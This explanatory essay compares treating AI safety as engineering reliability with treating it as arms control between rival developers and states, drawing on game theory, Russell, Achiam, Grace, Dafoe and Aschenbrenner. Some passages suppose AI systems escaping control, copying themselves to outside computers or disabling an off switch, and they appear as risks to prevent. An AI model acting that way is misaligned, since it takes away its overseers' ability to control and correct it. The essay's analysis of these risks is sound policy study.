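# Treating AI safety as engineering reliability rather than arms control

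## Two ways to describe AI safety, and what turns on the choice

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. If alignment fails badly enough, it can lead to loss of control, where a system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop or reverse its actions. People worry about this most with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

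People who agree that these dangers are real describe preventing them in different ways. Some compare safety to the strength of a bridge, a requirement of a working product that a builder wants for its own sake. Others compare it to limits on missiles, a concession worth making only if rivals reciprocate and someone can check that they have. A further group thinks the bridge comparison is premature because AI has no engineering discipline of that kind yet. The choice matters because the remedies differ. The world mostly needs research, training and standards if safety is ordinary good engineering, but agreements and ways to verify them if it is a concession.

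### One decision, two descriptions

Suppose a developer is about to release its strongest model, and late tests suggest the model may be unsafe. The safety team asks for three more months. A rival is about six weeks behind.

In the engineering framing, the developer has found a defect. The product isn't finished, and the rival's schedule doesn't change that, just as it wouldn't change whether a bridge can carry its load. In the arms control framing, the developer is weighing unilateral restraint, which means slowing, pausing or building more carefully without any promise that rivals will do the same. The delay may give the lead to a company that is no more careful, so that the world still gets an unsafe model six weeks later.

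At least one AI chief executive reportedly sees it the second way. In the press interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell relays the view of an unnamed executive who fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell says that if such executives slow down or pull out of the race, "they'll just get replaced". This account is second-hand, and executives have reasons to say they have no choice, but it clearly describes the pressure to stay in the race.

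Two ideas help explain that pressure. The safety cost is the speed or capability a developer gives up to lower the chance of disaster. An externality is harm that falls on people other than those who choose to run the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three months of extra work would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and that a disaster would cost the developer $200 billion and everybody else $10 trillion. The delay is then worth $2 billion to the developer (1% of its own loss) and $102 billion to the world, including the developer. If being three months late costs the developer $5 billion, releasing now leaves it $3 billion better off on average and everybody else $100 billion worse off. If the rival will soon release something equally dangerous, the developer has even less reason to wait, because the delay removes only part of the risk.

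### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The tables below use game theory to show what two developers, A and B, want when each can either restrain itself or race. Each developer ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's number comes first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

| | B restrains | B races |
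|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Knowing this doesn't change either side's best choice, and neither does a promise unless something punishes the side that breaks it.

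In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and prefers to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can slip away and catch a hare alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the top two outcomes, but A's best choice now depends on how confident it is that B will show restraint. If we treat the numbers as amounts rather than ranks, and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint, then restraint gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gives 1 + 2*p* and racing gives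 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point at every value of *p*. Good information about a rival can therefore make restraint the better choice in a stag hunt, but it can't do so by itself in a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither table fits a builder who wants safety whatever its rivals do. For that builder, restraint beats racing in both columns, so there is no dilemma. Taken strictly, the engineering framing is therefore a claim about payoffs, and it could be false. Race models address which payoffs AI developers face.

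Real rivals also misread each other. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in *World Politics*, examines how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation reduce arms races under different patterns of preferences, when rivals may bluff, have poor intelligence or misinterpret what they see. A developer faces a similar problem when it can't tell whether its competitor is really running three more months of tests.

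### Where the comparison came from

The comparison with nuclear containment goes back to Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a leading AI textbook. In 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed fears of self-directed AI as a distraction. He thought the danger came from physical devices such as cheap killer drones, and that it made little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them out.

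Russell (2014) disagreed in *Of myths and moonshine*. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the hope of power from atoms "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell worried about machines that are very good at pursuing an objective that leaves something out, whether or not they are conscious or malicious. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

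He proposed changing the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He thought calls to regulate basic research were infeasible and misdirected, but saw cause for optimism if researchers understood alignment as intrinsic to AI, "much as containment is an intrinsic part of modern nuclear fusion research".

A fusion reactor has to hold extremely hot plasma in place. If it fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops, so a researcher who neglects containment gets no energy. An ordinary fission reactor can make electricity without its containment building, which is there to protect the neighbours if something goes wrong. Russell chose fusion, the case in which safety and function are closest to being the same thing, and it is fair to ask whether AI is more like fusion or fission in this respect.

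He kept using the comparison. In July 2015, Sophos News reported an interview in *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons*, in which he said he wanted students to treat human values the way fusion researchers treat containment. He also named competition between companies or countries as one way misaligned AI could come about, so he had both framings in mind early on.

Writers often also credit Russell with saying that civil engineers don't talk about "bridges that don't fall down", because not falling down is part of what they mean by a bridge, but the 2014 essay doesn't mention bridges.

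### Three claims that the comparison runs together

Someone who compares AI safety to containment or bridge-building may be making a claim about what "working" means, what builders want, or what engineers know how to do. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

Describing AI safety as engineering reliability depends on what it means for a system to work. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, calls it "bad engineering" to build AI that optimises a fixed objective, and adds that if nobody mitigates the risks "there will be no benefits". This seems right for a system that escapes its developer's control, because nobody asked for that. It is less obvious that a model is badly engineered if it serves its customers well for years but carries a small chance of catastrophe. Most buyers would say such a model works, just as most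 drivers would say a car with a filthy exhaust works.

Russell's own writing offers mixed evidence on the separate question of whether builders' self-interest is enough to secure safety. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) sees strong economic incentives to build systems that defer to people. He imagines a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat for the children, because it accounts for the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. The incident puts the whole domestic robot industry out of business within hours. Since one careless firm could ruin all the others, he expects firms to form consortia and enforce standards.

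Two pages later, however, he uses self-driving cars as an example of a field in which the first company to succeed gains a self-reinforcing advantage, and in which careful engineering seems to count for less than demos and early rollouts. He writes that this kind of competition pushes companies to cut corners, and that nations feel the same pressure. He calls racing to human-level AI without solving the control problem a "negative-sum game" in which everyone's losses are unlimited. He opens the next chapter by listing good intentions, codes of conduct, legislation and economic incentives, which he says "are not enough".

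The robot story contains an externality, since the careless firm destroys its competitors' business along with its own. The same is true of nuclear power. According to Russell's figures, the world added about a tenth as much net new nuclear capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl. The industry therefore has a strong reason to want safe reactors, but any single operator has a weaker one, because much of the loss fell on companies and countries that had nothing to do with the accident.

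The remaining question is whether established engineering methods can deliver safety. Russell's *Human Compatible* illustrates the problem with a beam. A structural engineer may begin by calculating the forces on a perfectly rigid beam, which doesn't exist. If those forces would bend a real steel beam only slightly, the result carries over to the real world. If the beam is under heavy compression, a little bending causes more bending until the beam fails, so the engineer starts again with a flexible beam of known stiffness. The engineer has to know when the imaginary beam is close enough to the real one. Russell says that AI researchers have very little experience judging the assumptions behind their own proofs in this way, and he calls "provably beneficial" AI an aspiration rather than a promise.

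So Russell asserts the claim about meaning, thinks the builder's interest helps but is not enough, and treats the methods as still to be developed. Readers can easily miss these distinctions. In *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary of his Edge essay, the Cambridge research centre CSER wrote that his approach would "reliably and practically limit the risk" of catastrophe. CSER had turned the essay's conditional optimism, and its remark about what researchers should count as part of their job, into a forecast that they would succeed.

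### Building carefully and not building

The bridge comparison also obscures the difference between two kinds of restraint, building carefully and refusing to build. A bridge engineer's duty is usually to build carefully by surveying the ground, calculating the loads and adding a margin. Occasionally it is to refuse the job, because the ground won't hold or nobody knows how to span the gap. AI developers have to decide both how to test and monitor a model they intend to release and whether to train it at all.

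In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell says that companies should not build AI that matches or exceeds human intellect unless they already know how to keep control of it. He compares going ahead without that knowledge to developing nuclear power with no idea how to contain it. This is still an engineering argument, since an engineer who can't meet a requirement shouldn't build. But in practice it means stopping, which is what arms controllers usually negotiate about.

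Abstaining requires a much larger sacrifice from developers than building carefully does. Careful building requires spending on safety, but the developer still has a product to sell, and it may be a better one. A developer who abstains gives up the product, possibly to a rival. Some options fall between the two. At a 2018 workshop, someone asked what participants would do if they knew superintelligence would arrive within a decade. Russell answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. He thought they might accept because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, so even this proposal for partial abstention depends on developers having something to gain.

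### What arms control means

In everyday speech, arms control means a treaty that cuts weapons. The people who founded the field in about 1960 meant something broader. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) gives what it calls the most widely used definition, from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In that book, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin held that a country's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", and that the two sides share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that breaks out. In game theory terms, as the abstract of *The Future of Arms Control* puts it, military preparations are not zero-sum, because both sides can gain or lose at once.

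Others defined arms control more narrowly. Robert Bowie, writing in the same period, took it to include "any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability". The reference article *Arms Control and Arms Race* treats it as a relationship between actors and concludes that "unilateral arms control is an oxymoron", though one state may still act alone in the hope of a response. People who say that AI safety is arms control usually mean it in this narrower sense. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Schelling and Halperin counted unilateral initiatives and tacit arrangements as well as negotiated ones, and accepted that arms control might mean more of some weapons.

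The broad definition includes much that looks like engineering. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960, Schelling says that the United States and the Soviet Union have a common interest in avoiding the false alarm, panic, misunderstanding or "loss of control" that could start a war nobody planned. He meant control over forces and events, not over machines with goals of their own. A country can do some of what he suggests alone, such as improving its warning systems, keeping close control of its forces and preventing accidents. Other measures, such as observation posts on each other's soil, need the opponent's help. None of this depends on trust, and Schelling thought that openly admitting distrust might make an understanding easier to reach.

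Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes Schelling and Halperin as saying that nearly every objective of arms control is also an urgent objective of a country's unilateral military policy. He adds that the overlap shrinks if one side is highly aggressive, because some measures that make sense as military policy, such as keeping the enemy's missiles vulnerable, are then bad arms control.

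Schelling's essay also describes a clear case of restraint that does depend on the other side. The nuclear powers had stopped testing weapons without a treaty or any right of inspection. In his view, the expectation that "each will abstain only if the other does" held the moratorium together. He called it genuine arms control and admitted it was tentative. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

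The two framings therefore overlap, and it may not be obvious which one fits a given safety measure. A lock that prevents an accidental launch is worth having even if the enemy has none, whereas a test moratorium is much less appealing once the enemy starts testing. The developer with three months of work left can likewise sort its list by whether each item is worth doing regardless of what its rival does. Fixing a fault that would drive away customers probably pays for itself either way, but holding back a more capable model until somebody knows how to control it may not.

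## The case that safety is part of building AI

People who hold the engineering framing would expect that developer to find most of its list worth doing regardless of what its rival does, but for different reasons. Russell thinks a system nobody can vouch for is unfinished. Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thinks AI developers could get most of what they need from the safety practice of other engineers. The researcher Katja Grace thinks the winner of a careless race may lose along with everyone else. A commercial argument is that competition rewards safety because customers want AI that does as it is told, but this covers less than it first seems to.

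### Making safe AI and making AI safe

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) asked fellow researchers to stop talking about "making AI safe". He called the phrase a conceptual trap because it assumes that somebody hands over a finished system and the safety people then have to fix it, as if an alien spaceship had landed and they were told to make its contents safe for humanity. He wanted researchers to ask instead how to make safe AI systems, ones that are safe by construction.

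Russell added that researchers who did this properly wouldn't have to do any testing. Few engineers would agree. Aircraft designers aim for safety from the start and still test for years, because their calculations may have left something out. Russell asked for backup safeguards later in the same talk, and by 2026 he was citing aircraft testing as a model for AI. A more defensible version of his point is that a test should confirm a design engineers already have good reason to trust, whereas AI developers often test to find out what they have built.

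His own candidate for a safe design is the assistance game, a mathematical problem with at least one human player and one machine player. The machine has to act in the human's interests but is uncertain about exactly what they are. In an invented example, a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the plan is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). If it first lets the human review the plan and switch it off if the plan is bad, and the human judges correctly, the bad cases are worth 0 and the average rises to 6. The machine therefore does better by not disabling its off switch. The advantage shrinks if the human often misjudges, and disappears if the machine is certain the plan is good.

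In this design, obedience is part of how the machine does its job, much as holding the plasma in place is part of how a fusion reactor makes energy. Russell thinks researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that people will be happy with the result. In 2024 researchers had a version running in the video game Minecraft, where it worked out what a player was building and helped. He admitted that nobody could yet buy one to replace ChatGPT. So the strongest example of safety and function being the same thing is a research programme, and the systems companies sell work differently.

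### The airline that breeds birds

Russell explains what he thinks is wrong with those systems through an alternative history of aviation. After the Wright brothers' first flights, the industry abandons machines and breeds larger and larger birds. Once their wingspans reach 150 or 200 feet, the birds can carry passengers and attract nearly all the investment. The breeders then ask the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify the birds. It replies that in every test they have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can show that accidents will be rare. The breeders lobby Congress, get rid of the rules and carry on.

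Russell uses the parable to answer an argument he attributes to AI companies, that they can't make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would stop them and let China take over the world. He replies that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that the consequences are their problem. According to Koch, a columnist for The New World, Russell has also made the complaint more bluntly, calling it a "dirty secret" that developers have no idea how their systems work, because they grow them instead of designing them.

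Russell was still telling the story in January 2026. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) describes a question session at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads. Companies say they don't know how to meet any requirement on risk, and Russell responded, "That argument wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations". He suggested that training a giant black box may turn out to be the wrong way to build AI if it can't support the guarantees people need.

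This seems right about who should bear the burden of proof. A builder who can't show that a structure will stand doesn't usually get permission to open it just because showing it is hard. But Russell's parable gives less support to the view that builders want safety for its own sake, because the builders in it prefer the birds and beat the regulator. The defect is also much easier to see in the parable than in AI. An airline whose birds ate passengers would soon lose its customers, whereas a model that might escape control after another few years of development can have millions of satisfied users today.

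### Proof before release

Russell wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies and aircraft makers do. In an interview for Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe and benefit people, but concedes that it is hard to say exactly what "safe" means for AI, while it is fairly simple for an aircraft.

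He gets round this by picking out some obviously unsafe behaviours, which he calls red lines. The examples in his 2024 talk include copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. The developer would have to show in advance that its system won't do these things, and the system would have an off switch and a detector that nobody can remove as a backup. This demands less than proof of safety, since a system could cross none of the red lines and still do harm in a way nobody had listed. It is still well beyond what developers can currently prove.

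In September 2026 Russell applied the idea to a new essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the essay's warning about "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Amodei compared his remedy to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. Russell rejected the comparison in a Guardian column, which the Ukrainian news site Internetua summarised. He argued that a new aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He likened slowing down to buy time for safety research to Boeing launching a new plane every year and hoping to finish the tests by then. He and Amodei agreed, however, that models above a given level of capability should hold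 safety certificates.

The two images show how the framings differ. A safety car works only if all the drivers obey it, so Amodei's proposal needs rivals to act together. A certificate covers one aircraft, and the maker would need it even without competitors. But the certificate needs an authority that can ground the plane, and a national regulator can do that only within its own country.

Russell has also looked for ways to make unsafe AI a risk to the developer's own business. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that red lines put "the existential risk on the company", since a company that crosses one may lose its business. In the January 2026 session he made a similar case for legal liability, arguing that companies that must pay for harm need insurance, and that insurers require them to build safety processes. He pointed to the early days of domestic electricity, when fires and electrocutions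 led insurers to set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify products.

Liability of this kind would shrink the externality in the earlier three-month delay example. If courts could make the developer pay for everyone's losses, the delay would be worth $102 billion to it instead of $2 billion. But no company could pay $10 trillion in damages, and after a bad enough disaster nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore works best for harms a company can pay for and survive, and approval before release has to deal with the rest.

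Russell's last measure is for people who have no interest in complying, so it no longer relies on what builders want. He would have chips run only software that comes with a proof of its safety properties, which the chip itself would check.

### Borrowing from other engineers

Achiam's position is in some ways the more optimistic one, because it doesn't require a new kind of AI. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a review of his posts that he checked in draft, quotes him saying in March 2021 that if AI developers adopt the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He wanted it to become normal to look for hazards, rank them and write up the analysis so that others can follow it. He counted himself among the people worried about human extinction, and called their wholesale rejection of other fields' practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of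 otherwise very smart people had ever made.

In 2022 he proposed in more detail that somebody write a specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area in which people use AI. The following year he explained why he preferred this to more abstract work on whether AI systems seek power. He wrote that there is market demand for handing decisions to AI with little or no human oversight, so a strategy that depends on AI never getting power is "dead on arrival". He argued that engineers should instead ask how to stop a system from making financial decisions that could ruin its owner, or how to limit the computing power it can use to retrain itself.

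Russell and Achiam both admire aviation, but Russell would tell the bird breeders to build a machine they understand, whereas Achiam would presumably start by listing the ways a bird could drop a passenger.

Whether Achiam's approach is enough depends largely on how AI might fail. He considers extinction from AI possible but unlikely, and thinks physical limits largely rule out a very sudden leap in capability. If systems improve gradually and fail in ways that people notice and survive, engineers can correct them as they go. Aviation improved in roughly this way. The aeronautics researcher Mykel Kochenderfer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that air travel became so safe through incremental improvements, which involved both taking risks and repeated testing. This method works only if the industry can survive its accidents, including fatal ones.

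The reviewer of Achiam's posts agrees that ordinary safety practice is necessary and that some large developers fall well short of it. But the reviewer doesn't think it would be enough, except perhaps by making developers realise they need to stop. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and doubts that anyone could write a specification for a system that is valuable because it does things nobody foresaw.

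The idea still appeals to people who have worked inside the companies. In autumn 2026 David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic that AI must copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power (Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before each major release (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). As Chen's headline indicates, Robinson's example is a regulated industry, where operators don't decide alone how much redundancy is enough.

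### A race the winner can lose

Russell and Achiam mostly discuss what a careful builder would do, while Grace asks whether a selfish builder would have reason to do the same. Her 2023 TIME article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, begins with her survey of more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half thought there was at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Despite this, she writes, some people argue that careful developers must hurry, or somebody more reckless will build it first.

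She thinks this argument relies on the logic of a classic arms race, in which two sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but either would lose by stopping. One side could still win such a race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing may be the losing move.

If a developer can use only a system it controls, rushing can lower its chance of winning something useful. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of finishing first, and careful work gives the winner a 90% chance of keeping control of its system. Each then has a 45% chance of finishing first with a system it can use. If one of them rushes, its chance of finishing first might rise to 80% while its chance of keeping control falls to 50%. Its chance of a usable win would then be 40%, so it would do better to work carefully. These numbers are invented, and a small change can reverse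 the result. If the developer that rushed had a 60% chance of keeping control, its chance of a usable win would be 48%. The calculation also ignores what happens to a developer when its rival wins.

Grace says only that moving slowly could be the best choice for an individual, depending on things like how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's safety work protects everybody, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

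The thin ice analogy describes the danger better than the arms race does, because the runner can fall in. But it doesn't quite fit the bridge builder either, because if Bob is already running, the ice may break under the people who are walking. Grace also points out that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal about which company wins, while for most people it hardly matters. Partly for these reasons, she ends by recommending that people talk to each other, make commitments they can check, and lobby governments for rules and agreements. These are largely arms control methods, even though she rejects the arms race as a description of AI.

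### The safety that customers pay for

An assistant is a worse product if it ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files when asked to tidy them. A company that fixes these faults will probably take customers from one that can't, so competition gives companies a reason to pay for the fixes even if nobody is worried about extinction.

This argument is most persuasive if alignment is close to what customers want. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than a love of humanity. A business buying an AI agent would want much the same thing. In August 2022 Achiam posted that there was no clear distinction yet between alignment and capabilities work, and in March 2024 he added that this was still true. If he is right, a company that wants a more capable assistant will end up doing some alignment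 research whether or not it cares about safety. Yet the first point in *Six Thoughts* is that AI safety "will not be solved on its own".

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) warns that a high-stakes race makes everyone more willing to cut corners on safety. In the comments under a post on AI governance, a reader objected that competition often has the opposite effect, since people will pay extra for safer cars and baby products, and companies advertise their safety. The reader still expected competition to make AI less safe, but because of externalities. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the reader wrote, AI safety would not be a big problem.

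Allan Dafoe, whom 80,000 Hours later introduced as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, replied that they were using the word "safety" differently. He agreed that competition will encourage safety if it helps a company win, so he suggested thinking of "safety" as "the residual", the neglected part that does not contribute to performance.

Suppose a developer finds two faults in its new model. The model sometimes sends emails to the wrong people, and in very rare conditions it tries to copy itself to outside computers. Each fault would take a month to fix. Customers will notice the first and complain, so the company fixes it and calls the result a better product. Customers may never notice the second, and delaying the release by a month to fix it would reduce sales. On Dafoe's definition, only fixing the second fault counts as safety in the sense that matters for policy.

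The definition explains some of the disagreement between the two framings. People who call safety good engineering often mean all of it, including everything customers already demand, while people who call it a sacrifice usually mean the residual, which is costly almost by definition. Better behaviour in everyday use is therefore weak evidence about the residual, because competition would have produced much of that improvement anyway.

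Dafoe argued that externalities were only part of the problem, because a competitor may rationally take a greater risk with its own survival to stay in a closer contest. His example was an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize, so bidders waste money trying to outdo each other. The pressure to take risks depends on how much a little extra effort improves the chance of winning. It is weak for a developer that is far ahead or hopelessly behind, and can be strong when two are nearly level. On this account, a developer with a rival six weeks behind can face strong pressure to take risks, even if it would bear all the harm from a disaster itself.

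### What would follow if the view is right

If safety is part of a working system, a developer that needs three more months to make its system safe doesn't lose its lead by waiting, because it doesn't yet have a working system to release. This argument is most convincing when the fault would show up soon and hurt the developer.

It would also mean that developers could share safety methods with their rivals, though they have reasons both to share and not to. If one company's disaster could kill everyone or ruin the whole industry, its rivals should want it to have the best methods available. One of the differences Grace lists between AI and an ordinary arms race is that one party's safety work also protects others. But a technique that makes an assistant more obedient also makes it sell better, which gives a company a good commercial reason to keep it secret. And if Achiam is right that alignment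 and capabilities work are hard to separate, publishing the technique may also help rivals go faster. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for methods that deal with the residual, such as ways of detecting a model that tries to copy itself, because a company gives up little commercial advantage by sharing them.

Finally, a rival's recklessness would not excuse a developer's own. A bridge builder couldn't justify using thin steel by pointing out that a competitor used it too. Russell also doubts that China, the rival companies usually point to, is so reckless. Stellar Moments quotes him saying that it has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world". The bridge comparison is imperfect, because a bad bridge endangers the people using it but not a careful builder elsewhere. A careful AI developer may still be harmed by somebody else's system, which gives it a reason to care what its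 rivals do that a bridge builder doesn't have.

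## The case that restraint needs an agreement between rivals

The main weakness of treating AI safety purely as engineering is that a developer can't remove the danger from other people's systems by building its own well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of a disaster that would kill everyone. The chance that at least one causes it is about 9.6%. If one developer's safety work eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to about 8.6%, so its staff are in almost as much danger as before.

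There could be many developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most cognitive tasks. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least worried may act first.

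An aligned system might protect its maker if it arrived first and was powerful enough to stop anyone else's dangerous system. That possibility is one reason people who see AI safety as arms control disagree sharply about what to do.

### The same premises, opposite advice

Those who make this case generally agree that safety work slows development, that being first may be decisive, and that one party's restraint does not remove the danger from the others. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* contrasts this with ordinary engineering. In a normal market, nobody builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But Washington and Beijing may be in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe and each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

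People on opposite sides of the debate use these premises to argue against unilateral restraint. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 there were bills in both the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the American bill, arguing in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that it would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* it rejects a US ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament".

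Some people draw both conclusions. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) called for America to dominate AI through "deregulation and acceleration", and then for the two countries to prepare for superintelligence in the spirit of the superpowers avoiding nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

### Win first, negotiate later

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He even expects whoever leads to be able to disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

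Aschenbrenner writes that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful." He argues that governments would take the danger seriously enough to sign only once they believed in superintelligence, and by then they would also believe that a lag of a few months could be permanent. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more still couldn't escape retaliation. If both had disarmed to zero, a small secret arsenal would have been a huge advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be similarly unstable, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead before anyone else caught up.

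Aschenbrenner still thinks safety may require the United States to pause for six months in the middle of very rapid progress, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. A country could use part of a two-year lead this way, but a two-month lead would probably be too short. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. So his plan also leads to an arms control regime, but the United States would negotiate it after the race was effectively over.

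Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 post on X. Countries can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation stops anyone from firing first. If AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates think, he argues, building it and firing it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built an aligned system. He therefore thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reply that quotes him at length, puts the threshold much lower for anyone who thinks doom would be far worse than winning would be good.

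The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, has also opposed stopping. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. AEI objected within days in *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). AEI also warns in *Stop the AI Pause* that a unilateral halt could erode America's advantages over China, and notes that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

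The Soviet example is good evidence against relying on promises, but weaker evidence against agreements in general, because the biological weapons treaty had no inspection system. In September 2026, AEI also published a more conditional view by its scholar Hal Brands. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* says that a country considering a slowdown needs to get serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

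### Why a safe lead may be hard to keep

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a long lead, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why the United States might not get one. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China can keep up, and Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was poor enough to make theft easy. But if the United States stops the spying, China has to expect permanent defeat, which gives it a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. In a war game that the paper cites, the countries that were behind regularly went to war.

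China might hold back from attacking if it thought it could still win the race. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of a last-minute attack and hopes that offering China a deal would prevent it. For that to work, China would have to trust a country about to become overwhelmingly powerful to keep its word, and do so while it could still attack.

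The United States would also have to choose to use its lead for safety, because a lead lets a government slow down without giving it any new reason to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment.

### Agree and verify

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises for the sake of argument and conclude that cooperation makes more sense. They illustrate the problem with a United States that is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would leave America either destroyed or at China's mercy. A government that cares only about its own survival would build, because building carries a 10% chance of ruin and waiting carries a 20% chance.

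With the same numbers, if inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20% to 5%, waiting becomes the safer choice, even if neither government has gained any goodwill or trust toward the other. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the contest as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and argue that inspections only have to make cheating unlikely enough that neither side feels it must race to protect itself.

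Inspections have to show that the other side is complying without exposing its military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman admit that arms control for AI in general would probably fail this test, because armies and businesses use very similar systems for many purposes. They think superintelligence is easier to control because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add to the evidence.

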